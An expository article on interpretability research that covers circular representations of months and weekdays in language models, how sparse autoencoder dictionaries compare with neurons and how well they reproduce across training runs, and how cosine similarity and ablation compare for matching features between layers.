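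These large figures rule out chance but don't measure how strong the link is, because with thousands of features even a weak link would be many standard deviations from zero. At a finer scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms among the SAE's decoder directions, like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but found mostly noise. One source of this noise in the model's earliest activations was word length, which dominated the direction of greatest variance.

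### When cosine measures distance along a curve

A high cosine between two dates might mean that they are close in the calendar, but how far does this relation extend? Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, consider features with many possible values, such as dates, each represented by a vector of length 1. They assume that for nearby values the cosine depends only on the distance *d* between them, so that cos = *g*(*d*²), where *g* falls as *d* increases from 0. For two vectors *a* and *b* of length 1,

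$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 \quad \text{for small } d.$$

For small steps in the calendar, the distance between vectors is therefore proportional to *d*. Adding up these distances gives the length of any path along the curve of vectors, which is √(−2*g*′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the calendar. If the months form a perfect circle, this factor is π/6 per month.

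The theorem concerns paths made of small steps, and cosines between distant values can be misleading. Suppose the months follow Karkada and colleagues' formula with only the first two terms, and *λ*₂ is half of *λ*₁:

| Months apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, first term only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Cosine, first two terms | 0.74 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.33 |

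With two terms, January is as similar to July as it is to April. Modell and colleagues found ripples of this kind when they plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions instead of two.

They tested the theory by estimating distances along the curve in short hops between neighbouring points. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, these distances had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distances, although the cosines of far-apart dates did not fit. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, ordinary differences between years fitted poorly, but the correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers replaced each year with ln(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

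The logarithmic scale is plausible, but Modell and colleagues chose it after the first scale failed. They also had to reduce the vectors to a few directions before the dates fitted, and the directions they discarded often had clear structure. A cosine computed from the full vectors would mix information about the calendar with whatever that structure represents.

### Does the model compute with the circle?

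Months can form a circle simply because of how often they occur together in text, even if the network never uses the circle in a calculation. Other networks do calculate with circles. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, the way one adds hours on a clock. Every pair of numbers occurred together equally often, so co-occurrence could not have produced a circle. The network learned circles because it computes with sines and cosines. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when only the sine and cosine directions were kept, and to 3% when they were removed. A plot of a circle can't show whether the network calculates with it or whether it only reflects the training text.

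The evidence suggests that a large language model does not use clock arithmetic for months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model has a circle of months at the token "August". But at the last token, where it works out the answer, layer 18 combines the two inputs before any circle of months reliably appears, which happens only in layers 22 to 25.

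Instead, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction made it output the ordinary sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases. That figure includes answers exactly 100 too high. The model had often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. For example, it gave the wrong month for twenty months after October but had computed the correct sum, 30.

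In layer 18, the model represents the sum by its angle on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not on one that repeats every 12. It uses the same circles for ordinary addition. Only 28 neurons perform most of this computation, and setting them to zero cut the accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The researchers could also change the model's answers about months by using directions learned from ordinary addition, though they had to enlarge the circles tenfold.

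This is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions, which changed the month's representation at its own token in early layers. The model can use the circle to identify "August" and later represent it as 8. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions in one model, so other models or other kinds of questions could still depend on the circle.

Another test is whether positions between neighbouring days on the circle represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases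 unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the circle, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day by something other than the angle between days.

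When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's spoke, not around the circle into the gap between the two days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained without them.

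In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days by about the same vector. Each day's activations were therefore widely scattered, but they formed seven separate clusters once the researchers subtracted the shift. The days keep their order around the circle, so their angles still reflect the calendar, but the model appears to represent them as seven separate points. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might be represented differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave that test for future work.

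## Sparse dictionaries compared with the neuron basis

The search that found the months arranged in a circle began with the features of an SAE. A second SAE trained on the same model might have learned different features, and the search might then have found something else. It therefore matters whether an SAE's dictionary is a fact about the network or one of many equally good descriptions of it. Neurons are the alternative, since every network has exactly one set of them.

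### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE has two layers, an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector *x*, the encoder computes the strength of each feature *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and *c*ᵢ a constant. The decoder combines these strengths with the decoder directions *d*ᵢ to give the rebuilt activation *x̂*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of

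$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by halving every strength and doubling every decoder direction, without making anything sparser. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

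A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is not a basis, because a basis allows only one way of writing each vector. Suppose a dictionary for the plane contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two directions or as 1.41 times the diagonal. The L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the coefficients, is 2 for the sum and 1.41 for the diagonal. Training therefore favors the diagonal because of the penalty, not because anything about the vector makes that description the right one.

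The squared error also assumes Euclidean geometry. Doubling one ReLU neuron's activation and halving its output weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it makes the SAE's errors on that neuron count four times as much. Two equivalent networks can therefore lead to different dictionaries. This is less of a problem in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, where the only changes of basis that leave the outputs unchanged are rotations, reflections and overall scaling. Rotations and reflections preserve the squared error, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* removes differences in overall scale by normalizing activations to a standard average length. The loss still treats errors of the same length equally, whether or not later layers respond to them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) addresses this by training SAEs to preserve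 the model's output.

### The evidence for dictionaries

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic published the results that made SAEs popular. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. One author then scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it responded to. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, a language model read a description of each unit and judged which output tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

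One of the features responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, although the SAE had learned only from the model's activations, not its outputs. An SAE trained on a second model with different random starting weights contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature's.

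Some of the advantage over neurons may come from having eight times as many units, since each can then be more specialized. The dictionary also loses information. When the researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum value, the model described itself as the bridge. Raising another feature made the model report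 an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model ignore a real error. The model clearly responds to these directions, but such tests cover only a few features. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Dictionaries can also make two networks easier to compare. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its best match in another mixes that feature equally with two unrelated ones, their correlation is 1/√3, or 0.58, even if both networks represent the same features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks with 64 possible features. With 32 neurons, the networks matched much better when SAE features replaced neurons, and the score came close to its maximum of 1. With eight neurons, the score fell.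 The SAEs had 64 entries, the true number of features, which nobody knows for a real model.

### Larger dictionaries and composed features

A feature in one dictionary can split into several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. If the smaller dictionary had contained the network's true features, the larger one should have kept them and added some that the smaller one had missed.

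In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. When they added features one at a time from the SAE with 1,536 features to the one with 768, some lowered the reconstruction error because they added information the smaller SAE lacked, while others raised it because the combined SAE then counted the same information twice.

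Features whose cosine with the nearest decoder direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly helped, and those above it mostly hurt. The researchers added the helpful features and swapped the rest for their counterparts, which let them go from 768 features to 12,288 in stages, with the error falling on average at each one. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they had to lower the cutoff to 0.4, so a cosine that indicates duplication in one model may not in another.

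Some features in the larger SAEs were close to several features in a smaller one, which suggests they combined those features. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. In the earlier example, let (1, 0) stand for "blue" and (0, 1) for "square", so that the diagonal is "blue square". With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six individual features needs two active features per object, while a dictionary of nine combinations needs only one. If there is room for all nine, the penalty favours them, even though they add no information.

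To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another. A feature for "Einstein" was roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain features that aren't atomic, so no size gives a definitive list of features. The decomposition describes where the directions lie, but it doesn't show that the model computes the Einstein feature from these parts, since related features tend to have similar directions anyway.

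### Different random starting weights

Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with features P and Q in the other dictionary, and feature B has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Both A and B are closest to P, but the algorithm pairs A with Q and B with P because the cosines then total 1.6 instead of 1.0.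 Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine with its assigned partner in another SAE was only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore lack interpretable features that another would learn.

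The cutoff of 0.7 is strict. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, so a pair with a cosine of 0.6 is far more similar than chance would explain but still counts as unshared. The overlap also depends on how the SAEs are set up and trained. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered it, and longer training raised it. Overlap was also higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, which helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, found more than 90% of features shared.

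### Different directions in the same plane

A feature with no counterpart in another run may still belong to a structure that every run finds. For example, an SAE might have three directions to represent activations spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart work equally well at any rotation, so the random starting weights determine where they end up. If two runs differ by a rotation of 60 degrees, no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other. All six features then count as unshared, even though both SAEs found the same plane.

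Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation across several models, layers and types of SAE. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Unstable features, which were unlikely to reappear, tended to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that did reappear. In a synthetic model where they knew the true features, the SAEs also recovered the subspaces but not unique directions within them.

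Stable features also carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Removing one unstable feature had little effect, and unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Disagreement between runs therefore matters less when studying the model's overall behaviour, but these findings are little help in naming an individual unstable feature.

### Weight penalties and training data

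Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, made the dictionary more reproducible by adding a penalty on the squared weights during training. They kept every decoder direction at length 1, so the penalty acted only on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M from three random starts and matched features by nearly the same rule as Paulo and Belrose, but with absolute cosines. With the penalty, the share of matched features rose from under 2% to about 35%.

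These percentages exclude dead features, and the penalty left most features in the dictionary dead. In one setting, 16,384 features survived without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

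They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. But this comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid explanation to test. Counting all of those as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0%.

Another possible remedy is more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They applied Paulo and Belrose's rule and also counted the features that had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, regardless of cosine similarity. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK in which the number of active features can vary between tokens.

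| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Also both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its individual features stabilize. Having the same partner is weak evidence that features share a meaning. In one poorly aligned pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responded to the word "average" in statistical text, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

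These figures probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. With many thousands of features, this would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that smaller samples eventually lead to the same features as larger ones, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique up to the order of its features. The experiments with different random starts give reason to doubt that assumption.

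### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons avoid all of this variation, but researchers have often dismissed them as too entangled to explain a computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested that belief in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is".

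They first changed which activations served as the baseline. Each MLP layer of this model has 14,336 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into a vector with 4,096 entries for the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used this output vector as the "neuron" baseline, although it has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the matrix, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. These neurons are already something like a dictionary for the residual stream, since each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

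They also changed how they ranked the neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on a contrasting input, such as "The parent", to its value on the original one, and averages the gradients along the way. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats the network as linear around the input. It holds the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their current values, and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply each other. A neuron's score is then

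$$\text{score} = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where *v*(*x*) and *v*(*x*′) are its activations on the original and contrasting inputs and *m* is the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. RelP needs one pass back through the network instead of ten. The score also doesn't depend on the neuron's scale, unlike an SAE's squared error. Doubling an activation and halving the weights that read it doubles the difference and halves the gradient.

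To test a circuit, the researchers set every other unit to its average activation in the original, nonlinear model and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where *m*_none is the value with all units set to their averages. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also set the circuit itself to its average activations and left the rest running, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, and the gap to SAEs trained on MLP outputs disappeared. RelP improved the results for those SAEs only slightly.

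In a harder example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. An earlier study of a different model had found the same six groups using learned dictionaries. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers already knew from that study what to look for.

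Arora and colleagues found that an SAE isn't necessary for a small and faithful circuit, at least on the tasks they tried. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The results also don't show that neurons have single meanings, because a neuron may respond to things that a test on one task doesn't cover.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

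Some critics have a more basic objection to SAEs, which would apply even if every run produced the same dictionary. They argue that methods applied to one layer's activations in isolation find the patterns that best summarise those activations, while researchers want to find the units in which the model computes. The two can differ because activations inherit patterns from the data that the network never uses. For example, if a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve but the network treats them as independent, an SAE will still learn features for parts of the curve.

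A small network that approximates *x*² shows the opposite failure, in which the direction that matters doesn't stand out. Suppose ten neurons each apply a ReLU to a different linear function of *x*, and the output is a weighted sum of their activations. In the ten-dimensional activation space, only the direction of the output weights affects the output. The activations trace a bent curve through that space, and a method that summarises the curve won't necessarily pick out this direction. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations does, because it is the vector of output weights. But in a real layer, thousands of such computations may overlap, and no one knows in advance which outputs to differentiate.

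Colours and shapes raise the same problem. An SAE may learn "red square" and "red circle" when later layers read colour and shape separately, and we can't tell from the activations alone which description the network uses. A defender of SAEs can answer that little is lost. If a later neuron responds only to red, with a weight of 2, then "red square" and "red circle" both have a dot product of 2 with its weights, and the blue combinations have 0, so we can still see from these connections that the neuron detects red. On this view, an SAE is useful because it translates what the network represents into terms that people understand, even though the network itself doesn't use human concepts at all.

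This is probably the best reply, but it leaves many more features and connections to explain. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the SAE would need 10,000 combined features instead of 200, and the neuron for red would have 100 connections instead of one. The critics add that the same defence works for neurons, since they represent the activations without error and one could also reconstruct the network's features from them by studying later layers. That leaves readability as the SAE's main advantage.

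Bricken and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They chose a fairly weak method because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself can't access. They also argued that sensible effects on the output, like those of the Arabic feature, must come from the model, since the SAE never used the output in training. This rules out a feature that is only a pattern in the data, but it doesn't show that the direction is exactly right, because a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to the one that later layers read would still have 70% of its effect.

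### High scores from untrained networks

If readability is the main advantage, the scores that measure it need to separate what a model has learned from what was already in the text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples were the ones on which the feature was active.

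In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. A random network still gives the word "file" a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for "file", and the explanation "the word file" will be accurate. A high score therefore shows that the explanation fits the feature, but it doesn't show that the feature came from training.

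In the smallest models, random weights did score lower. This agrees with an earlier control in which Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single tokens, along with others they couldn't interpret. Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models but remained tied to one or a few in random models, a difference the scores didn't reflect. Comparing a dictionary with one from a randomised copy of the same model is therefore more informative than looking at the dictionary's average score.

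### When to use neurons and when to use a dictionary

Neurons are the safer choice for finding which parts of an MLP layer produce a particular behaviour. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and a researcher can follow the same neurons throughout a model's training. They can't directly describe the residual stream, because its axes aren't neurons, even though a few of those axes carry unusually large values. An SAE is a reasonable tool for the residual stream, especially for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

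A claim about a particular SAE feature needs further support. The feature, or at least the subspace it lies in, should reappear when the SAE is retrained with other random initializations and dictionary sizes, and ablating or steering it should have the expected effect. If a concept is missing from a dictionary, that is poor evidence that the model lacks it, because another run might well find it. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

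Leading teams were still using dictionaries in 2026, though increasingly alongside evidence about what features do. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. In June, Anthropic called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described his team's move towards testing its methods on measurable tasks related to the safety of current models in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A dictionary that helps with such a task meets that standard even if it isn't unique.

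## Matching features between layers: cosine similarity against ablation

Each SAE covers one place in a network, so following a concept through a 26-layer model takes at least 26 dictionaries, each with its own feature numbering. Researchers therefore need a rule for matching features in successive layers. A popular rule matches each feature to the one in the neighbouring layer whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own.

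Cosine similarity should work for matching features between layers because layers only add to the residual stream. A feature that a layer doesn't change keeps its direction, so the SAEs trained before and after that layer should both have a decoder direction close to it. In a model with RMSNorm, the cosine also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a rotation that preserves the model's function must rotate the residual stream the same way at every layer. This method also takes little compute, since multiplying two weight matrices gives every cosine between two dictionaries without running the model on any text.

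### Tracing a feature back through the layers

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) instead linked features in GPT-2 by the correlation between their activations. They compared about six billion pairs of features in neighbouring layers over 10 million tokens. One chain of features for "panic" ran through the first six layers with a correlation of at least 0.96 at every step. Other features seemed to combine earlier ones. For example, a feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two features in the previous layer, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, were also active.

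They also tried decoder cosine but dropped it after unpromising early results. They suspected that the residual stream's organisation changes over several layers, so the same meaning no longer has the same direction. The cosine also does not use the data passing through the model. When they tested their own links by ablation, stronger correlations tended to go with larger effects, but only weakly. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss a real cause. If either of two features is enough to activate a third, removing just one changes nothing.

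Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, returned to the cosine and built their method on it. For each residual-stream feature after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found the closest decoder direction in the stream before the layer and in the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP parts. They interpret the results as follows:

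| Cosine with the earlier stream | Cosine with attention or MLP output | Likely origin of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | carried over unchanged |
| high | high | modified by the layer |
| low | high | created by the layer |
| low | low | unexplained |

What counts as a high cosine similarity varies by layer and is partly a matter of judgement. A feature for particle physics measurements in layer 7 had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and 0.30 with a dark matter feature in the earlier stream. Laptev and colleagues class it as a modified feature because the physics theme continues, although by the table it looks like a new one.

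Laptev and colleagues tested whether the links were causal by removing a feature's closest match at one token and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. But many features stayed active after all their matches were removed, which they attribute to causes that their method misses. The test can't measure how many such causes there are, because every candidate was chosen for its high cosine similarity.

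Existing methods also match features less accurately when the layers are far apart, according to *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which tests a match by using one feature in place of the other. Laptev and colleagues match features only between neighbouring layers and join the matches into chains.

### Triples of features

To find causes that the cosine misses, one has to choose the candidates without it. Droste and colleagues did this for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 33,024 features each. They looked for triples made up of a state feature *s* in the residual stream before the layer, an update feature *u* in the output of the layer's MLP, and a target feature *t* in the stream after it. They score each triple by

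$$\text{interaction} = \frac{E[t \mid s,u] - E[t \mid s] - E[t \mid u] + E[t]}{\text{std}(t)},$$

where *E*[*t* | *s*,*u*] is the average activation of the target on tokens where *s* and *u* are both active, and std(*t*) is the target's standard deviation. Suppose the target averages 0.1 over all tokens, 0.3 when *s* is active and 0.4 when *u* is active. If the two influences simply added up, it would average 0.6 when both are active. If it actually averages 2, the numerator is 1.4, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 the score is 2.8.

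A run over 20 million tokens produced 199 million candidate triples, and filters for strength and frequency reduced these to 262,735. Droste and colleagues tested each remaining triple by ablating *u* on tokens where *s* and *u* were both active. They called the effect strong if *t* changed by at least two standard deviations on average, which happened in 38,125 triples (14.5%).

This threshold is lower than it sounds, because SAE features are inactive on most tokens and so have small standard deviations. A feature with strength 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a change of 0.2, a fifth of its strength when active, would count as strong.

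### What high and low cosines predict

In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither the state feature nor the update feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. In 62.1%, neither cosine reached 0.4. Linking features only by high cosines would therefore have missed most of the strong effects in this layer.

The cosine does much better when the question is whether a close match has an effect. The counts that Droste and colleagues report for cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.5 give the following breakdown:

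| Cosine between update and target | Triples | Strong effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,644 | 1,622 | 61.3% |
| below 0.5 | 256,880 | 34,249 | 13.3% |
| all | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |

Triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 are almost five times as likely to show a strong effect as triples in general, so a high cosine is good evidence of a causal link. A cosine below 0.5 hardly changes the odds, so it is almost no evidence against a link. Selecting triples by high cosine misses many strong effects, mainly because only 1.2% of triples have a high cosine.

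*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) also found that close matches tend to have the expected effect. It selected 2,872 features from Llama SAEs whose decoder directions were much closer to one token's embedding than to any other's. Each was active on its token at least once in the test text, and ablating the feature lowered the token's score in 88.3% of cases. Ablating an unrelated direction would presumably lower it about half the time.

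The figure of 88.0% probably makes cosine similarity look worse than it is. Droste and colleagues took their cutoffs from Paulo and Belrose, who compared training runs to test whether two features were the same. One feature can affect another without resembling it that closely. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, even a cosine of 0.4 is about 11 standard deviations above chance. An effect counts as strong whether the target rises or falls, but only positive cosines count as high, so an update feature that suppresses its target with a cosine of −0.8 would be a miss. The triples also overlap, since the same update and target can appear with many different state features.

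Cosine similarity did better in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues studied layer 22. Of 231,198 triples, they ablated only the 30,000 with the highest interaction scores, to save computing time. Among the 12,139 triples with strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4. Including the other 201,198 could change these percentages.

They also ranked the Gemma triples by cosine instead of applying a cutoff. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines included 68.2% of the known strong effects, compared with about 13% expected from a random 30,000 of the 231,198. Ranking by state–target cosine was practically useless for finding these effects, since the top 30,000 included only 13.8% of them.

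### How two poor matches can activate a feature

Suppose the state and update features have the decoder directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the target's encoder and decoder directions are both (0.35, 0.35, 0.87). The state and update features each have a cosine of only 0.35 with the target. Let the target's activation for a vector *x* be

$$t(x) = \text{ReLU}(0.35\,x_1 + 0.35\,x_2 + 0.87\,x_3 - 1.5).$$

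If only the state feature is active, with strength 3, the sum before the ReLU is 1.05 − 1.5 = −0.45, so the target stays at 0. The same is true if only the update feature is active. If both are active, the sum is 2.1 − 1.5, so the target has strength 0.6, and ablating either feature returns it to 0.

Only the target's encoder direction matters in this calculation. The MLP output goes straight into the residual stream, so removing an update feature of strength *f*ᵤ changes the target's input, before the ReLU or the selection of the largest values, by exactly

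$$-f_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u),$$

where *w*ₜ is the target's encoder direction and *d*ᵤ is the update feature's decoder direction. This dot product is another virtual weight, like those between tokens and output scores. It is as cheap to compute as the decoder cosine and closer to what the ablation measures. The decoder cosine can stand in for it only as far as the target's encoder and decoder directions agree. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found typical angles of 24 to 50 degrees between a feature's two directions, which correspond to cosines between 0.91 and 0.64.

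The example shows that joint activation is possible, but most of the strong triples in Pythia probably don't work this way. Their state–target cosines were mostly near zero and their update–target cosines were moderate, so the state feature may add little to the target directly and could instead act through the update feature. When Droste and colleagues ablated the state feature in 4,096 of the highest-ranked pairs, the update feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of them.

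Their main test removes only the update feature, so their claim that the two features act jointly is an inference. A direct test would remove each feature separately, then both together, and compare the effects on the target.

### When a feature is active and what it adds

Encoder directions affect when features are active and decoder directions what they add, so comparing them answers different questions:

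| Directions compared | Question |
|---|---|
| two encoder directions | Do the features respond to similar activation vectors? |
| two decoder directions | Do they add similar vectors when active? |
| an earlier decoder and a later encoder | Does the earlier feature directly raise or lower the later one? |

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) recommends comparing decoder directions to judge whether two features are redundant. It argues that sparsity shapes the encoder directions because activation vectors cluster around their mean, so a feature with an encoder direction close to the mean would be active on nearly every input. But each feature also has a constant term, which can keep it inactive on most inputs whatever its direction. The measured angles from the mean don't separate the two sets of directions either, with medians of 88 to 93 degrees for encoders and 90 to 94 for decoders.

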